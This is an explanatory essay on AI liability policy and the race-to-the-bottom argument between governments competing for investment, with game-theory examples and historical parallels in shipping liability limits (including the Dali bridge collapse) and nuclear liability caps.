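# Why governments hesitate to hold AI companies legally liable when they compete for investment

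## Legal liability and the race-to-the-bottom argument

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or put right harm one has caused. A homeowner can sue the manufacturer of a heater that catches fire. Similarly, someone can try to sue the company that built an AI model (the developer) if a chatbot invents a criminal record for them. Legislatures and courts decide how hard such a suit is to win and how much the loser pays, and therefore how much of the harm the company has to take into account.

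Governments also want to attract and keep AI companies, which bring jobs, tax revenue and construction. Many officials fear that tough liability rules will drive these companies to another state or country. This fear is much older than AI. Lawyers and economists call its general form the race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules one after another to attract or keep business, until all are worse off than if none had. Whether AI liability fits this pattern depends largely on whose law applies when a company in one place hurts someone in another.

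### How liability restrains a company

Liability gives a company a financial reason to fix a dangerous product, even if no inspector finds the flaw or orders the repair. Suppose a flaw will cause $10 million of injuries a year, and preventing them costs $6 million a year. A company that has to pay for the injuries will fix the flaw because doing so saves it $4 million a year, whereas a company that doesn't have to pay would only lose $6 million by fixing it. Kohler (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Technology Federalism*, arguing that state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which covers most injury claims) forces technology companies to weigh their financial exposure if their models cause reasonably foreseeable injury or loss.

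Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it took reasonable care. Either rule would lead the company in the example to make the repair, since a court would probably find it careless to save $6 million at a cost of $10 million in injuries. But if the repair still leaves $1 million of injuries a year, the victims bear that loss under negligence. Under strict liability the company bears it, which gives the company a reason to look for further improvements or to sell less of the product.

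The choice of standard probably matters more for AI than for heaters, because the victim has to prove negligence. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the opacity of AI systems, their changing behaviour and the long chain of companies behind them make it hard for a claimant to prove carelessness, a defect or even what caused the harm. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local company is a fairly clear defendant, but it is unsettled what Meta owes, if anything.

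Both victims and governments can sue companies. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can sue on the public's behalf, often under consumer protection statutes, and can seek penalties or a court order that changes what the company does. Most attorneys general are elected, and they may decide that a suit would hurt the state's economy, which isn't a concern for an injured person. A government that fears losing investment can therefore choose not to file its own suits, but it has to change the law to stop private ones.

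The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties before anyone has come to harm. Rules like these can prevent damage that no payment would repair, but someone has to foresee the danger. Tran doubts that even sophisticated lists of AI risks can anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. Liability requires much less foresight from the government, but it needs a defendant with money. A company worth $2 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, and past the first $2 billion it has nothing more to lose. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether the developers of the most advanced models will be judgment-proof.

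Legislators can also combine the two approaches. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers of the most powerful models a duty of care to avoid catastrophic harm. According to Kohler, the bill would also have required them to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down.

### How a state can weaken liability

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a defendant must pay, however large the harm. With a cap of $3 million a year, the company in the example above would save money by paying the $3 million instead of spending $6 million on the repair. Besides leaving victims undercompensated, caps can therefore change what the company builds.

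A liability shield is a law that bars certain lawsuits against a company, often with conditions. California gave tobacco companies one in 1987. Gary Schwartz (1996), in *Considering the Proper Federal Role in American Tort Law*, recalls that the Speaker of the state Assembly was then receiving "mammoth" campaign contributions from tobacco companies.

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, weakens liability only if Congress replaces the state rules with weaker ones or none. In Schwartz's main historical example, from 1908, Congress instead replaced state law on injured workers' claims against interstate railroads with a federal statute that was generous to the workers.

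The least visible way for a government to weaken liability is to keep the statute but not enforce it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold allege something of this kind in Ireland, where they say technology companies captured the privacy regulator and so blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Non-enforcement is hard to study because officials who decide against a suit rarely have to explain why.

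Much of the weakening of American product liability has come through smaller changes. *Selected Products Liability Issues* (2005), a Congressional Research Service survey of the fifty states, lists caps on punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation to punish the defendant), exemptions from strict liability for sellers who did not make the product, and statutes of repose, which end a manufacturer's liability a set number of years after the sale, even for injuries that happen later.

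### The argument from Brandeis to Cary

The classic statement of the race-to-the-bottom argument is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). In 1931 Florida had imposed a retail licence fee that rose with the number of stores an owner had, and thirteen corporations sued. The court ruled largely in the corporations' favour. Brandeis defended the fee with a history of how the states had lost control of corporations.

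Many states once limited how large a corporation could grow. New York capped a business corporation's capital at $2 million until 1881 and then at $5 million. New Jersey then offered easier terms, including a general power for one corporation to own shares in another, and businesses went there for their charters. New York dropped its cap in 1890. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, arguing that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. New York revised its law again later that year and in 1901, but the seven largest trusts of 1904 all had New Jersey charters. Brandeis described the competition among states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity." He concluded that the leading industrial states gave up their limits because they thought it futile to keep them, not because they had come to think the limits wrong.

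His evidence of motive is unusually good. A governor gave the fear of losing a company as his reason, and New York's comptroller complained in 1899 that the state's tax list reflected little of the great wave of new companies. But the states were competing for charters and the fees that came with them, and charters are very easy to move. General Electric could take a New Jersey charter without moving any machines.

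William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, updated the argument in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), by which time Delaware had taken New Jersey's place. Cary argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favoured managers over shareholders because the state depended on incorporation fees. He called the result a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards. The standard reply, made by Ralph Winter in 1977 and later developed by Roberta Romano, is that investors will pay less for shares in a company with bad legal protection, so managers who need investors have a reason to choose a state with good law. The dispute continues, and now includes Delaware's recent limits on shareholder lawsuits. The reply is of limited use to accident victims, such as pedestrians, because they have no shares to sell.

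Carried over from charters to liability, the argument needs these premises:

1. A government gains when a company settles within its borders.
2. The company can lower its liability by settling where the law is more lenient, and the saving is large enough to decide where it goes.
3. What the host gains from the company exceeds what lenient law costs the host's own residents, by enough to make the gamble worthwhile.
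4. Governments cannot bind one another to keep their rules.

If all these conditions hold, each government has a reason to weaken its liability law whatever the others do. Once every government has done so, the company has no reason to prefer any of them, and the harm remains.

### A worked example

Two states, A and B, want to host the same AI company. Each state chooses either lax law or strict law, which here means demanding liability rules of any kind. Hosting is worth 10 to a state, but a host with lax law loses 4 from injuries that the company neither prevents nor pays for. The company prefers lax law and picks at random if both states choose the same law.

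If both are strict, each has an even chance of gaining 10, an average of 5. If both are lax, each has an even chance of gaining 6 (10 minus 4), an average of 3. If only A is lax, A is certain to get the company and gains 6, while B gets nothing.

If B is strict, A gets 5 by being strict and 6 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 0 by being strict and 3 by being lax. So A does better by being lax whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both go lax and each gets 3, when each would have had 5 if both had been strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Together, the two states have gained no investment, because there was only one company to attract, and they now bear the harm.

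The result depends on the size of the harm.

| Harm from lax law | Both strict | Both lax | One lax, one strict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 each | 3 each | 6 for the lax state, 0 for the strict one | Both go lax |
| 6 | 5 each | 2 each | 4 for the lax state, 0 for the strict one | Both stay strict or both go lax |
| 11 | 5 each | −0.5 each | −1 for the lax state, 0 for the strict one | Both stay strict |

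With a harm of 6, each state does best by matching its neighbour. Undercutting a strict neighbour yields 4 instead of 5, and staying strict beside a lax one yields 0 instead of 2. It is therefore stable for both states to be strict or for both to be lax, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. A believable promise would be enough to keep both strict. With a harm of 4, a promise would be worthless because each state would gain by breaking it. With a harm of 11, the company does more harm than it brings in value, so a state would rather lose it than be lax. The incentives change when the harm passes 5, half the value of hosting, and again when it passes 10, the full value.

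Officials have to guess these numbers, and they are likely to underestimate the harm because the company announces the jobs on the day it arrives, while injuries come later, if at all. If officials guess that the harm is 4 when it is actually 11, they will compete hard and lose an average of half a point each.

The example also assumes that a lone lax state gets the company every time, which is a strong assumption because companies also care about skilled workers, electricity and being near their competitors. Suppose it gets the company only 60 per cent of the time, and the harm is again 4. If its neighbour is strict, a state now gets 3.6 from being lax and 5 from being strict. If its neighbour is lax, it gets 3 from being lax and 4 from being strict, so it does better by being strict in both cases. Being lax beside a strict neighbour is worthwhile only if the lax state gets the company more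 than five times in six. A modest effect on investment is therefore not enough to start the race, and a study that finds some effect doesn't show that a state was right to relax its liability rules.

### Can competition between states be efficient?

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, made the best-known case against the race-to-the-bottom argument in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), which dealt with pollution rules. He restated it in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). In his analogy, a state that admits a factory on certain conditions is selling the right to locate there, and the conditions are the price. Most people think competition between sellers of ordinary goods is healthy, so he argues that those who think it is harmful when states sell locations need to explain the difference.

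Revesz relies on a model that the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In their model, many jurisdictions compete for capital, which moves freely, while workers stay put. Each sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises wages. If a jurisdiction taxes capital above the cost of the public services it uses, capital leaves and residents lose more in wages than the tax raises, so competition pushes the tax down to that cost. Each jurisdiction then tightens its pollution limit until any further cleanup would lose residents more in wages than it is worth to them. Because the same people breathe the air and earn the wages, the limit they choose is best for them, and in the model it is also best for the country.

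Oates and Schwab's model gives a very different answer from the two-state example because it assumes that the last unit of capital brings a jurisdiction no more than it costs, so states gain nothing by competing for it. In the two-state example, the company is indivisible and worth 10 to whichever state gets it. Revesz accepts that the model's favourable result fails in such conditions. States that tax capital above the cost of services will relax their standards too far to attract more of it, while states that tax it below that cost will make their standards too strict because each new arrival drains the budget. In another model he cites, by Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, large factories have falling unit costs, and competition can make standards either too lax or too strict. AI developers are few and their projects enormous, so the two-state example seems closer to their situation than Oates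 and Schwab's model. But by Revesz's logic, a state that has already given a data centre generous tax breaks has less reason to be lenient about anything else.

Revesz also objects on practical grounds that if a national government stops states from competing over pollution, they will compete over worker safety instead, and if it stops that too, over "consumer protection laws or tort standards". Only a complete end to state autonomy would prevent all such competition. Four legal scholars, including Peter Swire, attacked Revesz's position in print, and he answered them in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). His objection about shifting competition seems weaker for liability than for pollution. If a federal floor under AI liability pushed states to offer tax breaks instead, those states would lose revenue, but people injured by a product could still recover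 damages.

Revesz also distinguishes the race to the bottom from the export of harm, which people often confuse with it. A state may tolerate a smokestack at its border because the smoke blows into the next state. Software exports harm far more easily, since most of a developer's users live outside its home state. In most cases, though, the home state's law doesn't govern those users' injuries. If it governed all of them, the host in the two-state example might bear a harm of 0.1 instead of 4, and lax rules would do it little harm.

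### The law of the place where someone is hurt

Under the place-of-harm rule, the law of the place where someone is hurt governs the claim, wherever the company is based. Michael Krauss (2002) gives the standard example in *Product Liability and Game Theory*. A consumer who lives in state A buys a product in state B that a company made in state C, takes it home and gets hurt there. State A's law applies. The company could move its factory from C to the most lenient state without changing what it owes, because its liability "in no way depends on the location of its manufacturing facilities".

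In the two-state example, the company sells in both states wherever it settles, and each state's law covers injuries to its own residents. The company's legal costs are therefore the same in either location, so it picks one at random whatever the laws are. A strict state has an expected gain of 5. A lax state has an expected gain of only 1, because its injured residents go without 4 in compensation. A state does better with strict liability whatever its neighbour does, as long as the level of harm is above zero. There is no race to the bottom because the company can't lower its liability by moving.

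Most American states have formally dropped the rule in favour of a looser inquiry into which state has the strongest interest in the case, but this has changed less in practice than it might seem. Symeonides's *Choice of Law for Products Liability* reviewed American court decisions between 1989 and 2004. When the victim lived, bought the product and was injured in a single state, courts applied that state's law 79 per cent of the time, whatever their official method and whichever side it helped. The rule is therefore a good approximation within the United States, but it is less dependable across national borders. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the episode raised awkward questions about which court could hear such a claim and which country's law would apply.

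Michael McConnell argued in a 1988 paper that a state has little to lose by being hard on out-of-state manufacturers if they gain nothing by moving. A state that expands liability gets larger payments for its own injured residents, while most of the cost falls on shareholders and customers in other states. McConnell therefore saw "a persistent and one-directional race towards ever-higher plaintiff recoveries", the opposite of a race to the bottom.

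Krauss turned the idea into a game with invented payoffs. If two states both have neutral rules, each gets 40. If both exploit outside manufacturers, each gets 5. If only one does, it gets 55 and the other gets −10. Each state does better by exploiting, whatever the other does, so both exploit and end up with 5. Manufacturers cannot offset the added liability by charging more in the harsh state, because its residents would shop next door and could still sue under their home state's law if they were hurt. Krauss also cites a count of published New Jersey product liability cases. At least one out-of-state manufacturer was involved in 3 of 10 cases in 1940–41 and 16 of 25 in 1980–81. The samples are small, but it is plausible that local victims now mostly face distant companies.

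The usual example is *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), a West Virginia case about whether a car's design had made the injuries from a crash worse. Justice Richard Neely reasoned that West Virginians were already paying for generous awards in other states through the price of cars, so they should be able to collect such awards too. His court would therefore adopt the rule most favourable to the plaintiff wherever other states disagreed on a point in such cases.

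Schwartz thinks the bias against out-of-state companies exists but is moderate, and his reasons are persuasive. Neely had just written a book denouncing this bias, and his judicial opinion reads like an attempt to provoke the US Supreme Court into intervening. Federal appeals judges, most of them from other states, wrote several of the landmark decisions that expanded product liability. State legislatures, where the bias should be strongest, mostly passed statutes that favoured manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s. Companies are few and well organised, while future accident victims don't know they will be victims. On the other side, Krauss reports a study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who found that elected state judges were biased against out-of-state companies and that federal courts were not.

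Schwartz notes that Michigan, home to many car makers, had a supreme court that took a conservative line on design defects, and that the supreme court of New Jersey, home to many drug companies, became more cautious in a case against one. Neither ruling could protect the home industry much, since most of its customers lived elsewhere and could rely on their own states' law, but the courts seem to have been lenient anyway. A government may likewise go easy on an AI company because it is local, familiar and a large employer, even when there is no real prospect that the company will leave.

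### Four degrees of escape

A threat to leave is only as good as the escape it would bring, and legal rules differ greatly in this respect.

A company can escape some rules by reincorporating in another state, which takes some paperwork and usually a shareholder vote. These are mainly the rules on disputes between shareholders and directors, because the law of the state of incorporation governs little else. Brandeis and Cary were both writing about rules of this kind, so their evidence applies poorly to liability for injuries.

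A company can escape other rules by moving its operations, because those rules apply where an activity takes place. If a state makes it expensive to test driverless cars on its roads, the company can test them on another state's roads. The place-of-harm rule doesn't prevent this, because any accidents will then happen in the other state. Moving is expensive, but the threat to move is credible.

A third group of rules applies wherever the customer is, so a company can escape them only by giving up its sales in that market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) mentions a reading of certain provisions of the EU's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the Act by moving themselves or their models elsewhere. Companies do sometimes leave a market or stay out of it. Lancieri and colleagues point to Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and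 to the AI models that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld in Europe. A government may be more willing to treat a threat to leave as a bluff if its market is large.

A company cannot escape some obligations by moving. Leaving a state does not cancel a claim for an injury that has already happened there. A developer also cannot be sure of keeping its model's statements about a person out of the place where that person lives. However, a plaintiff who wins may struggle to collect the money if the company has no property within the court's reach.

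Companies can also stay and disobey. In Lancieri and colleagues' model in *AI regulation* (2025), a government first decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and at the end a company may withdraw. In their account, evasion flourishes where a government lacks the technical capacity or the political will to close loopholes. A government that fears losing investment has, almost by definition, too little political will to close them.

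A company may also threaten to move even when moving would not reduce its liability. The threat can still work because the jobs would leave with the company. Krauss similarly concedes in a footnote that harsh liability rules may be a sign of a general climate hostile to business, which can repel investment even where the rules themselves could not. Economists have tried to measure whether investment responds to liability in studies of small aircraft, medical implants and doctors.

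### Three motives, and three questions

"We will lose out" can mean several things. A governor usually means losing local investment, because offices, test sites and data centres might go to another state. All of the reasoning above applies to this concern, which depends on whether the company can gain something by moving.

Governments also fear that legal costs will slow their own companies while a rival country's companies press ahead, even if no company relocates. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) that Western companies divert engineers and capital into compliance, while Chinese competitors face "no comparable burden at home". *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes Chinese AI companies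 as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives, which is also a burden, though of a different kind. The place-of-harm rule only partly answers this fear. A Chinese developer that sells in Ohio faces Ohio's law like anyone else, but a company with most of its customers in countries where victims rarely sue will still have lower costs overall.

The third motive is avoiding trade penalties. Another country may threaten tariffs or other penalties unless a government drops a rule that hurts the other country's companies. The threat doesn't require any company to move. The losses from keeping the rule then depend on how much the threatened country exports to the one making the threat, not on how mobile AI companies are or how much harm they do.

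Officials tend to run these motives together, and a company's lobbyists have little reason to help them pull the motives apart. Three questions, put to each case, make that easier:

1. Did officials give lost investment or lost advantage as their reason? Legislators may weaken liability because they think a rule badly drafted, or because a donor asked them to, and such a case tells us little about competition between governments.
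2. Could the company have escaped the rule by moving? If it could not, officials may have given something away for nothing, though they may also have feared a departure made out of spite.
3. What happened afterwards to investment and to the people harmed? Governments count new factories more readily than injuries that nobody paid for, so the second half of this question is often the harder one to answer.

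## Shipping: limits on what shipowners owe

In 1734 British shipowners persuaded Parliament to limit their liability, partly by pointing out that foreign owners owed less. The year before, a court had made a shipowner pay for a cargo of bullion that the ship's captain had stolen. London shipowners petitioned for relief from a hardship "to which no owners of ships are exposed in other trading nations", as the barrister Michael Thomas recounts in *British Concepts of Limitation of Liability* (1979). Parliament limited an owner's liability for theft by the captain or crew to the value of the ship and its freight (the fee for carrying the cargo). According to the act's preamble, the purpose was to increase the number of ships and avoid discouraging merchants from investing in them.

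Dutch and French law supported the petitioners' argument. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had written in the previous century that Holland limited a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship and its freight, because people would otherwise be afraid to invest in ships. France had put a similar rule into its maritime code in 1681.

Parliament then widened the protection. In 1786 it extended the limit to theft by outsiders and abolished liability for fires on board. It extended the limit to collisions in 1813 and to deaths and injuries in 1854. A merchant who puts goods on a ship can insure them or look for a carrier with better terms, but the owner of a ship hit by another has made no agreement with that other ship's owner.

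### The United States matches Britain, then goes further

Congress passed its own Limitation of Liability Act in 1851. The steamboat Lexington had burned on Long Island Sound in 1840, killing many people, and in 1848 the Supreme Court held its owners liable for property lost in the fire. Alarmed shipowners petitioned Congress. Senator John Davis of Massachusetts said Americans were competing with British carriers and "cannot afford to give them any very great advantage over us". Hannibal Hamlin of Maine, who managed the bill, asked why Congress should not offer shipowners as many inducements as England did.

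These speeches appear in the lawyers' arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore et al. v. American Transportation Co* (1861). The lawyers had a reason to stress ocean competition, since their clients had lost groceries in a fire on Lake Erie and wanted the Act confined to the sea. But the court, which ruled against them, also said that one of the Act's aims was equality with England and the rest of Europe. In a later case, other lawyers argued that the senators had mostly discussed how harsh it was to make carriers pay for fires that were nobody's fault. Congress probably had both concerns in mind.

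Senator Joseph Underwood of Kentucky objected that farmers would have less security for their goods and pay no less for freight. To win over inland senators, Hamlin accepted an exemption for vessels used on rivers and in inland navigation, where the argument about British competition didn't apply. But in *Moore* the majority applied the Act to the Great Lakes. Justice John Catron dissented, arguing that American ships had no competition there. In 1886 Congress extended the Act to rivers, canal boats and barges.

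The best-known statement of the Act's purpose comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norwich Company v. Wright* (1871), a case that arose after the steamer City of Norwich rammed a schooner in Long Island Sound and both sank. Justice Joseph Bradley wrote that the law was meant to encourage shipbuilding and "to induce capitalists to invest money in this branch of industry". He reasoned that people willing to work ships had plenty of daring but little capital, and that investors would be trusting their money to sailors they could not supervise. He compared the cap to the limited liability of investors in corporations.

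Bradley's court also had to decide when to value the ship. English courts used its value just before the accident. Bradley's court chose the older continental rule, under which an owner could surrender whatever was left of the ship afterwards, and suggested that the owner of a ship lost entirely would owe nothing. American owners had asked for the same terms as British owners, and this rule gave them better ones.

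### What the Dali's owners offered to pay

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. Six days later, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to clear them of liability or else limit it under the 1851 Act. Their *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) sets out how they calculated the limit.

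| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the ship before the accident | $90 million |
| Less estimated repairs | −$28 million |
| Less estimated salvage | −$19.5 million |
| Plus pending freight (36 days' hire at $32,500 a day) | +$1.17 million |
| Proposed limit | $43.67 million |

Under the old English valuation, the limit would have been about $91 million. Under the American one, it falls by a dollar for every dollar of damage to the ship. The Dali's hull policy covered the ship for $90 million, but American courts don't count insurance payments toward the limit, as the Marine Review's *The Ship is the Source and Limit of Liability* explained in 1897. If the Dali had sunk beyond recovery, its owner could have collected the insured value and, under the cap, owed almost nothing for the bridge. For deaths and injuries, Congress added a minimum in the 1930s, now $420 per ton for seagoing ships,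 or about $40 million for the Dali.

The claims were far larger than the proposed limit. The federal government alone sought over $100 million, according to the Justice Department, and the ABA Journal reports that Maryland officials expect a new bridge to cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. When the cap applies, the court divides the capped amount among claimants in proportion to their proven losses. Even at the lower estimate for the bridge, claimants would have received about one cent for each dollar they lost.

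The cap applies only if the fault occurred without the owner's "privity or knowledge". An owner normally keeps the cap if the captain made a misjudgment at sea, but loses it if the company's managers knew about a defect or should have found it. Federal accident investigators traced the Dali's blackout to a loose signal wire and put some of the blame on the shipbuilder, Hyundai. Maryland and the bereaved families argued that Synergy couldn't use the Act because it only managed the ship, but Judge James Bredar rejected that argument in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

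He never ruled on what the companies knew, because nearly everyone settled before the trial due to start on 1 June 2026. Maryland accepted $2.25 billion, about fifty times the proposed limit. The state had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and judged this the most it could recover, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) lists a further $100 million for the federal government and undisclosed sums for the families and the injured survivors. The companies evidently took the risk of losing the cap seriously. Even so, Maryland's settlement covers only about half the expected cost of the bridge.

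Similarly, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its owner, Transocean, tried to limit its liability to about $27 million but ended up paying $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims' Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

Apart from the cap, a 1927 Supreme Court decision will leave many of those who lost income in Baltimore with nothing. It generally bars claims for economic loss by people whose own property was not damaged. Simpson (2026) reports in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* that Bredar applied the decision on 25 August 2026 to dockworkers, exporters, a sugar company and others. The city can still pursue its claim for a damaged water main, and the county its claim for waterways and shorelines. Four cargo claims can also proceed. Maryland also intends to pursue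 Hyundai. Synergy faces criminal charges and pleaded not guilty in July. Lawyers for the city and county argue that a conviction would rule out the cap.

Grace Ocean and Synergy are Singapore companies, and the Dali sailed under Singapore's flag. Under the place-of-harm rule, American law governed the claims regardless of the flag, so a lower American cap would have given the companies no reason to register the ship in the United States. Congress passed the cap to help American shipowners compete with British ones, but in this case it was protecting a foreign owner against an American state.

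### Britain charges by the ton

By 1862 the British government had noticed that a liability cap based on a ship's value favours owners of poor ships. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, the minister proposing a change told the House of Commons that the existing law was "offering a premium on the employment of bad ships". Parliament replaced it with a cap of £8 per ton, or £15 per ton if anyone had died or been hurt.

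Suppose two 1,000-ton ships cause a collision that damages only property. One is worth £20,000 and the other, old and badly maintained, is worth £3,000. Under the old law, each owner would owe at most the value of their ship plus freight. Under the new law, each would owe at most £8,000. The formula was still crude, because a small vessel can do enormous damage. One member of Parliament pointed out that a tugboat with a registered tonnage of 20 might sink a valuable cargo of silk and owe only £160.

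British owners now also complained that the law favoured foreign owners. If a British and a foreign ship collided on the high seas and both sank, the British owner could owe £8 per ton, while a foreign owner sued in his own country could settle the claim by giving up the wreck. Charles McArthur, a Liverpool MP, asked Parliament to give British owners equal treatment. According to Hansard, he warned that owners were transferring more British ships to foreign flags every year.

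The race-to-the-bottom argument fits high-seas collisions better than the Dali. French courts applied the law of a ship's flag to such collisions, so an owner could lower its liability by registering elsewhere. But McArthur offered no evidence that liability was driving the transfers. Sir Fortescue Flannery, who supported the same bill, said old ships were sold abroad because foreign buyers could load them more deeply and still run them at a profit. In 1900 Parliament extended the cap to damage to docks and other fixed property, but still calculated it by the ton.

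American shipping lost ground to British shipping after 1862 despite more lenient liability, so leniency was not decisive for investment. McArthur still wrote of Britain's "maritime supremacy", and the Marine Review complained in 1897 that the United States was a "pigmy" among maritime nations despite its liability laws. The American Civil War and Britain's lead in building iron steamships probably mattered much more than liability. The cap may still have attracted some capital, but too little to make up for those disadvantages.

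Governments eventually dealt with the competition by treaty. A 1957 convention signed in Brussels set common limits based on tonnage, and Britain adopted them the next year. Inflation had been eroding Britain's limits for nearly a century, and the matching limit for dock and harbour owners rose from £8 per ton to £24, according to Hansard (1958). A second convention, in 1976, raised the limits and made them much harder to break. An owner loses protection only by intending the damage or by acting recklessly while knowing that it would probably occur.

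A treaty of this kind lets states make the believable promise that was missing from the two-state example, because no member gains by undercutting another. It also commits every member to a cap. Under the 1976 convention's current limits, the owner of a ship the size of the Dali would owe at most about $60 million for property damage and twice that for deaths and injuries. The United States has ratified neither convention. Maryland probably recovered far more under the 1851 Act, which protects careless owners less, than it would have under the treaty.

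### Why the American limit has lasted

Shipowners defend limitation mainly by arguing that nobody can sensibly insure an unlimited risk. With a fixed maximum, an insurer knows the most it can lose. The Dali's voyage was supposed to earn about $1.2 million in hire, but it cost the companies and their insurers more than $2 billion. Sir Albert Rollit, another supporter of McArthur's bill, argued that merchants will not invest unless the risk bears some proportion to the return. Limitation also brings all the claims into one court, so the first claimant to win can't take everything.

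The Dali settlement weakens the argument about insurance. The ship was worth $90 million at most, so most of the $2.25 billion almost certainly came from insurers, who had evidently sold far more cover than the cap required. They may have charged less for it because they expected the cap to usually hold, and premiums could rise without the cap. Predictability is a better argument for limits based on tonnage than for the American rule, because under the 1851 Act the Dali's companies faced a bill of either $43.67 million or billions, depending on what a judge thought their managers had known.

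The older justifications for limiting shipowners' liability are weaker now. The French jurist Valin thought the fear of losing the ship was enough to make an owner choose a reliable captain, but hull insurance now removes most of that fear. Managers can now contact a ship at sea at any time, which owners could not do in 1851. Bradley worried about capitalists risking their whole fortunes, but most ships now belong to companies whose shareholders can lose only what they invested. The Act also limits what those companies themselves owe.

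The Act has survived partly because few people outside the industry know about it. The Marine Review wrote in 1897 that hardly anyone but investors in ships understood the law. Later extensions also gave it supporters, such as barge owners, who had never faced British competition. When a disaster attracts attention, the parties tend to settle before a court applies the cap. Congress has narrowed the Act when the victims drew particular public attention. In 2022, it excluded many small passenger vessels after the owners of a California dive boat had invoked the cap over a fire that killed 34 people.

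The Act also never required owners to carry insurance, so a company might be unable to pay victims even the low capped amount. When Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents a century later, it required insurance in exchange.

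## Nuclear power: liability caps in the United States and India

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. A 1957 government study estimated that a very severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, while insurers would cover only about $60 million. A utility that built a reactor therefore risked bankruptcy, as did the manufacturer that supplied it. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million and the federal government would pay the rest.

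Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the law was meant to remove a barrier to private companies and make sure there was money for victims. Under the place-of-harm rule, a reactor manufacturer would have gained nothing by moving abroad. But utilities could keep burning coal, so their reluctance was a serious obstacle.

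### How the American system pays

Congress later replaced the government's share with the industry's own money. Each nuclear site must now carry $500 million of private insurance, which cost the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the pool and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, the industry can owe at most about $16.3 billion for one accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

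Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion comes to about $47 million per reactor. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take two years. If the damage used up the whole pool, collection would take nearly seven years. If the damage exceeded $16.3 billion, Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

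The U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* describes the cap as part of an exchange in which owners must buy insurance and take on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, they must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Victims depend heavily on this arrangement because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

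The largest test so far was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million then available. But the NRC decided that the accident wasn't severe enough to trigger the waiver of defences. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed about 2,000 injury claims for lack of evidence. The waiver wouldn't have helped these claimants, because it doesn't remove the need to show that radiation caused their illness.

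No American accident has ever exhausted the first layer of insurance, so the industry pool remains untested.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because owners would pay into the pool separately for each of the three reactors. Victims would receive about half of their losses unless Congress added more.

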